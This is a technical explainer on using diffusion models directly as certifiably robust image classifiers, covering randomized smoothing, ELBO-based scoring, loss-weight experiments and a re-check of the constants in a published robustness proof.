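# Diffusion models used directly as certifiably robust classifiers

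## Background: robustness certificates and diffusion models

A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to remove noise from images. People mostly use diffusion models to generate pictures, but a model that can denoise images of a named class can also classify images. A diffusion classifier tries each class label and chooses the one under which the model denoises the image best. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, proved that small enough changes to an image cannot alter a diffusion classifier's prediction, and they calculated a size limit for those changes for individual test images. This kind of guarantee is called a robustness certificate. The proofs draw on research into both certificates and diffusion models, which developed separately.

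### Adversarial examples

An image classifier can label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy that people cannot distinguish from the original. A copy made deliberately to cause such an error is called an adversarial example. To make one, an attacker takes an image x with true label y and adds a perturbation δ, too faint to notice, so that the classifier f assigns x + δ a label other than y. Finding δ is rarely hard. The usual method uses much the same gradient calculation as training a network, but changes the pixels instead of the weights.

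Most work on certificates measures the size of δ by its L2 norm. An image is a list of D numbers between 0 and 1. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, D is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. The L2 norm of δ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to those numbers, which is the straight-line distance between the two images. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that a norm of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale, 100 pixels by 25 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8. A norm of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes every value by a little over two steps. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reports that modern classifiers often have an accuracy near 0% when an attacker can make changes with a norm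 of up to 0.5.

### Surviving attacks and having a proof

The obvious test of a defense, attacking it and counting the images it still classifies correctly, measures robustness only to the attack used. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reported that seven of nine uncertified defenses from a single 2018 conference relied on hiding useful gradients, which an attacker can work around.

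DiffPure, a defense based on diffusion models, is another example. It adds noise to the incoming image and uses a diffusion model to remove it, in the hope of removing the attacker's perturbation too. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, compare reports of its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The original paper reported 70.64%. Two later groups attacked more carefully and measured 46.84% and 45.83%, and a third group, which held the defense's random draws fixed, measured 16.8%. The last setting is arguably harsher than a deployed system would face, but the fall from 70% to 46% came from better evaluation alone. Language-model agents can now break some defenses without human help. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, found that such agents could break 37% of a set of real-world defenses.

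For a given image, a certified defense provides a radius R and proves that every image within L2 distance R receives the same prediction, whatever method an attacker uses. Exact methods determine whether a class-changing perturbation exists, but when Cohen and colleagues wrote, none had scaled beyond moderately sized networks. The alternative is a conservative method, which may decline to certify an image that is safe. The true distance to the nearest class change can therefore be much larger than R.

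Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a paper on the gap between certificates and practical security, that a certificate guarantees only a constant prediction, not a correct one. An image that an attacker has already altered can therefore be certified with the wrong label. In their example, a classifier that outputs the same class for every input with a fixed probability of 0.75 certifies every image but is useless. An L2 certificate also offers little protection against rotating or shifting the image, since either can produce a large L2 distance. Because a certified prediction can be wrong, researchers report certified accuracy at radius R, the share of test images that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies with a radius of at least R. The constant classifier would score badly on this measure.

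### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is the technique behind most of the certificates discussed here. It takes any base classifier f and builds a new one, g, whose prediction is the class that f gives most often to noisy copies of the input:

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise is Gaussian, independent in every pixel value, with standard deviation σ (the noise level). Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

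1. Draw a small number of noisy copies (they used 100), run f on each, and take the most common class as the guess for the top class.
2. Draw a much larger fresh batch (they used 100,000) and count how many copies f assigns to that class.
3. Turn the count into a lower bound p_A on the true probability of the top class, using the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. They set the chance of error at 0.1%.
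4. Find an upper bound p_B on the probability of the runner-up class, and compute the radius.

The fresh batch in the second step matters because choosing the winner and measuring its lead on the same votes would flatter the winner. The radius is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes about 1.28 and 0.99 becomes about 2.33.

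In practice, people skip the separate estimate of the runner-up and set p_B = 1 − p_A, which treats all the votes the top class did not win as votes for a single rival. The formula then simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and the procedure abstains if p_A is not above one half. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64. To get a lower bound of 0.9 from 100,000 votes, the top class needs roughly 90,300. If the certifier could also show that no rival had more than 5%, the full formula would give about 0.73, so the shortcut can reduce the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues found that the leftover votes typically go to one runner-up, in which case the reduction is small.

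The formula is easiest to explain with two classes. When an attacker shifts the image by δ, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The certificate relies only on the fact that f assigns at least a share p_A of the original cloud to the top class. The worst classifier consistent with this fact has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ, and it still assigns the top class a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the shifted cloud. This share is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The argument assumes nothing about how f works inside, so it applies to networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the general formula is tight, meaning that the bounds p_A and p_B alone cannot certify a larger L2 ball.

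Sampling imposes two limits. Even if all n copies receive the same label, the lower bound p_A is below 1, which limits R. With a 0.1% chance of error, the maximum R is about 3.8σ for 100,000 copies and 3.2σ for 10,000. The guarantee also applies to g, the majority over all possible noise, whereas a quick prediction from a few copies only estimates g. An attacker who stays inside the radius may still make the vote so close that the procedure abstains.

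A larger σ makes it possible to certify larger radii but lowers accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues' classifier with σ = 0.25 labelled 77% of clean test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 42% at radius 0.5. Its certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was zero, because that radius is larger than the maximum it can certify. With σ = 1.0, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose to 22%, while accuracy on clean images fell to 47%.

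### Why an ordinary classifier fails on noisy copies

This is only useful if f classifies noisy images well, which an ordinary classifier does not. Gaussian noise moves an image a long way because it is added in thousands of dimensions. At σ = 0.5, a noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image typically lies about 28 units of L2 distance from the original (σ√D), compared with a radius of 0.64 in the worked example. A network trained only on clean photographs can't be expected to label such copies correctly. Its votes scatter across classes, so p_A drops and the radius shrinks or disappears.

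Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, measured how poorly randomized smoothing works with classifiers trained only on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed version of an ordinary network had an accuracy of about 10% even without requiring certificates, the same as random guessing. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, a smoothed version of a standard ResNet-50, a common image network, had a certified accuracy of 4% at radius 0.5. Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem by training the base classifier on noisy images from the start, but this rules out using a classifier already trained on clean images.

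### Diffusion models as denoisers

A diffusion model learns from noisy images by design. Training starts from a clean image x and adds Gaussian noise at one of many levels:

x_t = x + σ_t ε, where ε ~ N(0, I)

The index t runs from 1 to T and σ_t grows with it, from noise that is barely visible to noise that buries the picture. This is the forward process, and it involves no learning. The learned part is the denoiser h(x_t, σ_t, y), a network that receives the noisy image, the noise level and a class label y, and returns an estimate of the clean image. Training adjusts the network to make the squared error

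‖h(x_t, σ_t, y) − x‖²

small on average over training images, noise draws and noise levels. Each level has its own loss weight w_t, which sets how much errors at that level count. A version without y learns from unlabelled images in the same way.

Under squared error, the best possible denoiser outputs the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by how likely each one is. With little noise, only images close to x are plausible, so the output is sharp. With a lot of noise, almost any image is plausible, and *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022) shows that the ideal output approaches the mean of the whole dataset. A class label narrows the set of candidates. A denoiser given the label "cat" should average over cats, so its estimate will tend to be better if the image does show a cat.

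Papers use several equivalent formulations of these models. Many networks predict the noise ε instead of the clean image; subtracting σ_t times the predicted noise from x_t gives the image estimate. Some papers also scale the image down as they add noise, using √α_t x + √(1 − α_t) ε. Dividing by √α_t gives the form above, with σ_t² = (1 − α_t)/α_t.

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and applying the denoiser repeatedly at falling noise levels. Karras and colleagues needed 35 network evaluations (forward passes) for each CIFAR-10 image. Classification does not use this loop, but its compute is still naturally measured in network evaluations.

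### Discriminative and generative classifiers

Most image classifiers are discriminative: they learn p(y|x), the probability of each label given the image, and nothing else. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), how probable the image is among images of class y, and gets to the label through Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / Σ p(x|y′) p(y′)

where the sum runs over all labels y′. If every class is equally common, the rule picks the label that makes the image most probable. The idea goes back at least to Fisher's discriminant analysis in 1936. It fell out of favour because modelling whole images is hard, and until recently the available models were poor at it. A diffusion model does not output p(x|y) directly either, and its denoising errors have to stand in for it.

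Diffusion classifiers can be expected to have some robustness because a generative model has to account for the entire image, whereas a discriminative network can stop learning once it has found any feature that predicts the label, including an accidental one. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested this idea on medical slides, training on images from three hospitals and testing on a fourth. Their diffusion-based classifier reached 90.8% accuracy at the new hospital, against 78.3% for standard discriminative training. This is encouraging, but the test did not measure robustness to adversarial examples. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that adversarial robustness does not carry over to shifts of this kind, and there is little reason to assume that robustness to such shifts carries over to adversarial examples.

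### Cleaning images or being the classifier

A diffusion model in a robust system can either clean images before another network classifies them or classify the images itself. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) treats these uses as separate lines of work.

In certification, cleaning the input with a denoiser is called denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues introduced. Each noisy copy passes through a denoiser and then a separate, ordinary classifier, and the majority vote and the radius formula apply to the pair as if it were a single base classifier. The denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added, which is much easier than finding and undoing the attacker's perturbation, and diffusion models are already trained to do it. Carlini and colleagues therefore took a ready-made diffusion model, chose the step whose noise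 level matched σ, and ran the denoiser once per copy. The classifier did better with this single pass than with the full step-by-step process. Their explanation is that the first pass already has all the information in the noisy copy, and each later step adds fresh noise and can only lose some of that information. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) gives a similar reason for using a single pass, that errors accumulate over many steps.

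DiffPure also cleans images, but it has no certificate because it lacks the vote over noisy copies and the radius formula. The intuition behind it, that purification moves attacked images closer to their clean originals, may also be wrong. Liu and Wei found that purifying attacked CIFAR-10 images increased their average L2 distance to the clean originals, from about 1.1 to 3.6 with the standard sampling method. Denoised smoothing doesn't need this intuition to hold, because its certificate depends only on the vote counts.

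Chen and colleagues argue that the ordinary classifier at the end of denoised smoothing largely limits how well the whole system can do. A diffusion classifier doesn't need this second network, but in its basic form, like an ordinary classifier, it is designed for clean images, and randomized smoothing would give it noisy ones. To deal with this, Chen and colleagues first derived a radius without any noisy copies, from a limit on how quickly the diffusion classifier's output can change, and then rebuilt the classifier so that it could accept noisy images.

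## Turning denoising error into a class prediction

A diffusion classifier needs a trained class-conditional denoiser and no further training. Given an image x and K possible labels, the procedure is:

1. Pick a noise level σ_t, draw Gaussian noise ε, and form the noisy copy x_t = x + σ_t ε.
2. Run the denoiser on x_t once for each label y. This gives K estimates of the clean image, h(x_t, σ_t, y).
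3. Compute the denoising error ‖h(x_t, σ_t, y) − x‖² for each label.
4. Repeat at many noise levels, multiply each error by the loss weight w_t, and add up the results for each label to get a total S_y.
5. Apply a softmax to the negative totals, exp(−S_y) / Σ exp(−S_y′), and predict the label with the largest value.

Step 3 is possible because the clean image is the input. The right label helps little when the picture shows through the noise or when hardly any of the picture is left. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, tried single noise levels on a dataset of pet breeds and found the highest accuracy near the middle of the model's 1,000 levels. However, spreading the evaluations evenly over the whole range worked better than repeating the best level with fresh noise. With ten classes and all 1,000 levels, one prediction takes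 10,000 network evaluations, though reusing each noisy copy for every label and dropping unlikely labels early reduce that number.

Three groups arrived at this method at about the same time in 2023. Li and colleagues (2023), and Clark and Jaini in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023), both used models that generate pictures from text, with prompts such as "a photo of a dog" in place of class labels. Chen, Dong and colleagues wanted a classifier that could withstand adversarial examples. They presented theirs in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2024, first released in 2023), and several of them went on to write the certification paper. An earlier paper, *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (2021), used closely related models on CIFAR-10 but computed the likelihood by integration instead of adding up denoising errors. It reported the best accuracy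 of any generative classifier at the time, but also that the models were vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

### From Bayes' rule to denoising errors

Bayes' rule with equally common classes justifies the procedure, but it requires log p(x|y) for each label. A diffusion model defines p(x|y) only indirectly, by generating images step by step from pure noise. Countless paths end at the same x, and p(x|y) is an integral over all of them that nobody can compute.

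The evidence lower bound (ELBO) avoids the integral by averaging over paths that are easy to sample, namely those that the forward process creates by adding noise to x. Because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, the result can only fall below log p(x|y). The bound splits into one term per step. Each term compares two Gaussian distributions for the slightly less noisy image: the correct one given x, and the model's, which has the estimate h where the correct one has x. The two have the same variance, so the divergence between them depends only on how far apart their centres are, and that distance is proportional to ‖h − x‖. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, the conditional ELBO is

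log p(x|y) ≥ −Σ_t w_t E‖h(x_t, σ_t, y) − x‖² + C, with w_t = (σ_{t+1} − σ_t)/σ_{t+1}³

where E is the average over noise draws and C is a constant. (The last step, from the least noisy image to the clean one, adds a term that does depend on the label. Li and colleagues drop it because it is usually small.) Putting the bound in place of log p(x|y) in Bayes' rule cancels C and leaves the softmax of step 5. If some classes are more common than others, adding log p(y) to each label's score corrects for it.

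The weak point is the substitution. Write G_y for the gap between log p(x|y) and its lower bound. For two labels, a and b,

log p(x|a) − log p(x|b) = (ELBO_a − ELBO_b) + (G_a − G_b)

and the classifier uses only the first bracket. The theorem in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* assumes that the gap shrinks to zero for every label, though the paper concedes that some gap is inevitable in practice. The assumption is stronger than necessary, since equal gaps would cancel, but nothing in training makes them equal. If a model happened to have learned dogs less well than cats, the gap for "dog" could be larger, and the classifier would lean towards "cat" for reasons that have nothing to do with the image. *Timestep Weighting* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for image generators, states the general point: a difference between two ELBOs does not bound the log-likelihood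 ratio.

The softmax values are less reliable than the ranking of the labels. In their main formula, Chen and colleagues divide each total by D × T, the number of pixel values times the number of noise levels. This doesn't change which label is chosen, but it makes the values much closer together than the probabilities from Bayes' rule. Separately, Clark and Jaini found that their estimates of the totals were too noisy to give well-calibrated probabilities. The number of network evaluations needed to rule out the other labels was a better guide to confidence.

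### A one-dimensional example

The calculation is possible by hand if each "image" is a single number. Suppose the two classes follow Gaussians with means μ = +1 and μ = −1, both with variance 1. The input is x = 0.4, and the classifier uses a single noise level, σ = 1, with a loss weight of 1.

Since the class and the noise have the same variance, the ideal denoiser's output lies halfway between the noisy value and the class mean:

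h(x_t, μ) = (x_t + μ)/2

With x_t = x + ε, the estimate misses x by (μ − x + ε)/2. Squaring this and averaging over ε gives an expected denoising error of

((μ − x)² + 1)/4

The error is (0.36 + 1)/4 = 0.34 for the class at +1 and (1.96 + 1)/4 = 0.74 for the class at −1. The classifier picks the class at +1 because its error is lower, and this is correct because 0.4 is closer to +1. The noise contributes 0.25 to each error, and the rest comes from the distance to the class mean.

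The softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.60. Bayes' rule with the true densities gives 0.69, so a single noise level with an arbitrary weight picks the right class but understates the confidence. Using every noise level with the ELBO's weight corrects the confidence. At noise level σ, the two expected errors differ by 1.6σ⁴/(1 + σ²)². For closely spaced levels, the ELBO weight is 1/σ³ per unit of σ, and integrating the product from zero to infinity gives 0.8, which is exactly the true difference in log-likelihood. So with a perfect denoiser and all noise levels, the gap causes no error in this example.

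*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* works out a case comparable to the two-Gaussian one, using a finite set of examples. With an ideal denoiser, the classifier scores each class by the distance from the input to weighted averages of that class's examples. The nearest examples get most of the weight, so the classifier is a kind of soft nearest-neighbour rule.

### The choice of loss weight

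People seldom train diffusion models with the ELBO weight, because other weights produce better-looking pictures. Turning such a model into a classifier therefore requires choosing between the weight from the derivation and the weight from training. Chen and colleagues compared six choices of weight on 512 CIFAR-10 test images, using a diffusion model from Karras and colleagues. That model's training weight is a scale factor, (σ_t² + σ_d²)/(σ_t²σ_d²), where σ_d is a constant, multiplied by a bell curve in log σ_t that favours a middle band of noise levels.

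| Loss weight on the squared image error | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Training weight (both factors) | 94.92% |
| Bell curve only | 93.75% |
| 1/σ_t | 90.23% |
| Scale factor only | 88.67% |
| Uniform (1 at every level) | 85.76% |
| ELBO weight | 44.53% |

The first two rows differ by 1.2 points, which is only six of the 512 images and means little. With the weight from the likelihood bound, the same network's accuracy on the same images drops to 44.53%, a difference far too large to be chance.

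Chen and colleagues conclude that the classifier's weight should match the training weight, and that accuracy improves as the two get closer. Their numbers fit this but come from one model. Li and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind, five or six percentage points rather than fifty, with DiT, a diffusion model for ImageNet whose training gave equal weight to noise-prediction errors at all noise levels. (Equal weight on noise errors corresponds to 1/σ² on image errors, so it isn't the uniform weight in the table.) Keeping that weight gave 77.5% accuracy at 256 × 256 pixels, against 71.6% with the exact variational bound. At 512 × 512 the figures were 79.1% and 74.0%.

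Clark and Jaini found the opposite on Caltech101, a dataset of about 100 object classes, where Google's text-to-image model Imagen reached 62.0% accuracy with the likelihood weight and 56.1% with its training weight. A simple hand-made weight reached 68.9%, and a weight fitted to labelled examples reached 70.2%. The choice hardly mattered for Stable Diffusion, another text-to-image model, which scored between 71.4% and 73.1% with all four weights. The training weight is not always the best, though it seems a sensible first guess. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025) calls these classifiers "tricky" in practice and puts loss weighting first in its list of design choices.

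The one-dimensional example suggests why the ELBO weight does so badly on CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.1, the expected errors for the two classes are 0.00984 and 0.01000, a difference of 1.6%, and the ELBO weight multiplies both by 1,000. A denoiser that did 2% worse than the ideal under the correct label would reverse the comparison at that noise level, and the weight would magnify the mistake. A real network could easily make such mistakes, especially if its training put little emphasis on low noise.

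Clark and Jaini's results partly support this explanation. They report that Imagen classifies poorly at very low noise levels, and that their hand-made weight helps by giving those levels less emphasis. They suspect that Stable Diffusion is less sensitive because it adds noise to a compressed representation of the image, whereas Imagen, like the CIFAR-10 model, works directly on pixels. Low noise can't be the whole explanation, though, because it doesn't explain why the likelihood weight beats the training weight on Imagen.

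### Does the method classify by likelihood?

In the CIFAR-10 test, the weight most closely connected to the likelihood came last, 41 points behind a weight of 1 at every noise level. This suggests that the usual description of diffusion classifiers as likelihood classifiers doesn't fit the ones people use. In that description, the denoising errors provide an estimate of log p(x|y), and Bayes' rule is then used to predict the class.

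The fault may lie with the network, which is too inaccurate at the noise levels where the ELBO weight is largest. With an ideal denoiser, that weight gives the right answer, as in the Gaussian example, but no such denoiser is available in practice. Once the training weight replaces the ELBO weight, the total is no longer a lower bound on log p(x|y), so the derivation doesn't apply to it.

*Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation* (Kingma and Gao, 2023) partly justifies using loss weights other than the ELBO weight. If the ratio of the loss weight to the ELBO weight never falls as the noise grows, the weighted sum of errors equals, up to a constant, an average of ELBOs for noisy copies of the image. A classifier using such a weight would choose the class under which these noisy copies are most probable, which is still a likelihood rule. Clark and Jaini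 cite this result to defend their hand-designed weight.

The result doesn't cover the best weight in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Kingma and Gao list the training weight of Karras and colleagues among those that fail the condition, because its ratio rises and then falls. Their formula still applies, but some of the ELBOs enter the sum with a negative sign, so the sum is not a bound on any likelihood.

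A newer account leaves the same gap. In *Demystifying Diffusion Objectives*, Shi and Titsias (2025) object that Kingma and Gao never explain why ELBOs of noisy data should be better for training. They instead consider a model in which the true reverse process replaces the network for the last, least noisy steps. They prove that replacing more of these steps gives a better bound on average, and that a weighted sum of such bounds reproduces the usual training losses. The true reverse process adds a term that nobody can compute. Training can ignore this term because it doesn't depend on the network's parameters, but in a class-conditional version it would generally differ between labels, so a classifier could not drop it. A weight whose ratio rises and falls would also give some of the bounds negative signs again.

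A diffusion classifier seems better described as comparing weighted denoising errors. Likelihood theory suggested this comparison but does not seem to justify the weights that make it work. The certificates still hold, because they are derived for the classifier as a function from images to scores and do not require the scores to be likelihoods. The lack of justification is a bigger problem for the usual explanation of why the method should be robust. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* argues that diffusion models estimate probability density accurately across the whole space of images, so the classifier should give accurate class probabilities even for unusual inputs. That argument requires the scores to follow the density, at least roughly.

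### Accuracy on clean images

A robust classifier also needs to be accurate on ordinary images. Li and colleagues compared the DiT classifier with standard networks trained on the same ImageNet data, using 10,000 validation images and 250 evaluations per class. DiT reached 79.1% accuracy, higher than the 77.7% of ResNet-101, a large convolutional network, but lower than the 81.2% of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The comparison may understate what a diffusion classifier could do, because DiT's training used only horizontal flips to vary the images, while discriminative training typically uses much heavier augmentation.

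The difference between diffusion and discriminative classifiers is larger without labelled training data. Li and colleagues' classifier built on Stable Diffusion reached 88.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 61.4% on ImageNet. OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a discriminative model that matches images with text, reached 97.3% and 76.8%. The two models learned from different data, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

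*Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) finds that discriminative models still do better overall than generative classifiers on ImageNet and three of its variants, although the DiT classifier beats all but one of them on a set of sketches. The paper's own classifier uses an autoregressive image generator instead of a diffusion model. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, its accuracy is within one percentage point of the DiT classifier's, with 1/89 of the computation. The paper also tested MeanFlow, a newer type of model that generates images in far fewer steps, but this speed did not lead to better classification, apparently because MeanFlow's prediction errors are larger.

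In medical imaging the results are closer. Deltadahl, Gilbey and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Classification of Blood Cell Morphology*, trained a diffusion classifier to identify blood cell types and compared it with two strong discriminative networks on three datasets. The diffusion classifier was the most accurate on two datasets (86.48% against 85.74% for the better of the other two, and 99.35% against 99.17%) and the least accurate on the third (96.43% against 98.99%). When the test images came from a different microscope, camera and staining technique, its balanced accuracy, the average over cell types, was 85.85%, against 74.38% for the best competitor.

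### Shortcuts and changed conditions

The blood-cell result fits the idea that generative classifiers are less prone to shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* tests this idea most fully, using five benchmarks that include the hospital slides described earlier. Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch and tuned it only on data resembling the training set, so that nobody could adapt a method in advance to the change between training and test data. They compared the generative classifiers with discriminative ones trained either in the standard way or with one of three methods designed to counter shortcuts. For four of the benchmarks, the table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group, such as blond men in CelebA, who are rare in the training data.

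| Benchmark | Ordinary test data: generative | Ordinary test data: best discriminative | Shifted data or worst group: generative | Shifted data or worst group: best discriminative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds) | 96.8% | 90.8% | 79.4% | 32.9% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 91.2% | 94.1% | 69.4% | 68.9% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 98.3% | 95.2% | 90.8% | 78.3% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 62.8% | 52.1% | 35.8% | 31.8% |
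| CivilComments (toxic text) | 79.8% | 90.6% | 61.4% | 58.1% |

The generative classifier is ahead on all five harder tests, by anywhere from half a point on CelebA to 46.5 points on Waterbirds. On ordinary test data, it loses on two benchmarks, including CivilComments, where it trails by almost 11 points. CivilComments is also the only benchmark where the generative classifier is a language model instead of a diffusion model.

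Li and colleagues trained larger discriminative networks to check whether size explained the diffusion network's advantage, since it has 395 million parameters and the smallest discriminative network has 26 million. The larger networks did little or no better. On CivilComments, they also compared two networks with the same architecture and size. The one trained to predict the label from the text scored 35.7% on the worst group, while the one trained to model the text given the label scored 61.4%. Adding a text-modelling objective to the label predictor did not help, which suggests that the advantage comes from modelling the input separately for each class, not from generative training in general. On examples where the shortcut worked, the training signal faded quickly for the discriminative model but stayed roughly constant for the generative model.

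Clark and Jaini found a related difference using pictures that combine the texture of one class with the shape of another. Imagen made fewer than half as many errors as CLIP, a discriminative image-text model, at identifying the shape. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that ordinary classifiers get wrong, the DiT classifier of Li and colleagues scored 30.2%, against 20.8% for the best discriminative network. They note that a ResNet-50 helped select those photographs, which may put similar networks at a disadvantage. Their classifier showed no comparable advantage on two other shifted test sets.

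*CNS-Bench* (2025) provides direct counter-evidence. It measures how much accuracy classifiers lose as snow or a cartoon style is gradually added to images. On about 12,000 images, the DiT classifier lost 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for an ordinary vision transformer and 5 for one with self-supervised pre-training. The gap grew as the changes became more severe.

A small simulation by Li and colleagues may help explain why the results conflict. They generated data with one reliable feature, one shortcut and many noise features, and compared a generative linear classifier with a discriminative one. When the reliable feature varied little within each class, the generative classifier almost completely ignored the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, while the discriminative one needed thousands. When they raised the reliable feature's standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.6,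 the generative classifier performed worse than the discriminative one on both ordinary and shifted data.

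## A radius from the classifier's own smoothness

The first certificate that Chen and colleagues derived gives a minimum distance an attacker must move an image to change its predicted class, which none of these accuracy figures provides. It applies to the diffusion classifier as it stands, without randomized smoothing. Each class score is already an average over Gaussian noise, so it cannot change faster than a known rate. The larger the predicted class's lead in score, the farther the attacker must move the image.

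### Why averaging over noise makes the scores smooth

Take any function f that assigns each image a value between 0 and 1, however erratically, and average it over Gaussian noise around x. As in randomized smoothing, a change of δ to the image shifts only the cloud of noisy copies. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, and the two averages can differ only because of the part that doesn't overlap. The largest possible difference is

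2Φ(‖δ‖/(2σ)) − 1

At σ = 0.5, a change to the image with an L2 norm of 0.1 can alter the average by at most 0.08, even if f jumps from 0 to 1 between neighbouring images. For small changes δ, the limit is close to ‖δ‖/(σ√(2π)), so the average has a maximum slope of about 0.4/σ.

The denoising error at one noise level is an average of this kind, with the network inside f. The network can be arbitrarily irregular as long as its output is bounded. The only complication is that the clean image x also appears in the error without added noise, because the classifier compares the network's estimate with it.

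### The proof, step by step

Write z_y for the score of label y, which is minus the total S_y divided by D × T:

z_y(x) = −(1/(DT)) Σ_t w_t E‖h(x_t, σ_t, y) − x‖²

The theorem assumes pixel values and network outputs both lie between 0 and 1. Clipping the network's outputs to this range guarantees the second condition. It never increases the denoising error, because the clean image lies in the same range. Chen and colleagues also assume the network is differentiable, but the argument doesn't really need this.

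**1. Move the derivative off the network.** The expected error at noise level σ_t is an integral over all noisy images u:

∫ p(u|x) ‖h(u, σ_t, y) − x‖² du

where p(u|x) is the Gaussian density centred on x. The network's input is u, which is only a variable of integration, so it stays put when x changes. The derivative therefore acts on the Gaussian density and on the x in the comparison, and never on the network. This is the central trick of the proof, because the gradient of a large network has no useful limit of its own. The derivative of the density is the density times ε/σ_t, which gives a first term of

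E[(ε/σ_t) ‖h − x‖²]

*GREAT Score* (2023), a paper on estimating robustness with generative models, uses the same identity under the name of Stein's lemma.

**2. Bound on the first term.** The quantity ‖h − x‖²/D lies between 0 and 1, since it averages D squared differences that are each at most 1. The component of the noise ε in any fixed direction is a standard normal variable, whose average absolute value is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. The first term therefore has norm at most (D/σ_t)√(2/π).

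**3. The second term is at most 2√D/σ_t.** This term comes from the x in the comparison, and Chen and colleagues write it as E[(h − x) · 2/σ_t]. The vector h − x has D entries of size at most 1, so its norm is at most √D.

**4. Add up the noise levels.** Multiplying by the loss weights, summing and dividing by D × T gives a Lipschitz constant for every score:

L = (1/T) Σ_t (w_t/σ_t)(√(2/π) + 2/√D)

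**5. Softmax.** The class probabilities p_y are a softmax of the scores, so Chen and colleagues multiply L by 1/(2√2), their bound on the softmax's gradient.

**6. Turn the slope into a radius.** Suppose the top class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B. In the worst case, the first falls at the maximum rate while the second rises at the maximum rate, so the gap closes at twice the Lipschitz constant. Dividing the gap by this rate gives the published radius:

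R = √2 · T(p_A − p_B) / ((2/√D + √(2/π)) Σ_t w_t/σ_t)

The same division works directly on the scores, giving R = (z_A − z_B)/(2L), which makes step 5 unnecessary. Chen and colleagues used this version in their experiments.

Both versions use exact averages over ε, but a real classifier estimates them from a finite number of draws. Chen and colleagues suggest bounding the error with a Bernstein inequality, which limits how far a sample average of bounded quantities is likely to be from the true average. As with randomized smoothing, the guarantee then has a stated maximum probability of error and covers only the classifier that uses the exact averages.

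### Checking the constants

Three of the constants in the proof do not survive a re-derivation.

| Step | Published | Re-derived | Effect on the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1/(2√2) ≈ 0.354 | 1/2 | Published radius too large by 41% |
| Comparison with x | 2√D/σ_t | 2√D | Too small for σ_t below 1, too large above it |
| Gaussian average | √(2/π) ≈ 0.798 | 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 | Published radius too small, by up to about half |

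The softmax probability of one class depends on all K scores, so its gradient is a weighted sum of their K gradients. If every score has a slope of at most L, the slope of the probability is at most L times the sum of the absolute coefficients. Chen and colleagues instead use the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients, which is smaller and can underestimate the slope. For example, if two classes both have probability 0.5 and their scores have opposite gradients, v and −v, each of length L, the gradient of the first probability is 0.25v + 0.25v = 0.5v, which is larger than their constant allows. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) shows that the absolute coefficients for a class with probability s add up to 2s(1 − s), which reaches its maximum of 1/2 at s = 0.5. Nair also lists nine papers that use 1 as the constant, which is safe but loose, and another that uses 1/4, which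 is too small.

Differentiating ‖h − x‖² with respect to x while holding h fixed gives −2(h − x). The sign doesn't affect the norm, but the published term also divides by σ_t, which it shouldn't. This makes the term ten times larger than necessary at σ_t = 0.1, which is safe, but ten times too small at σ_t = 10.

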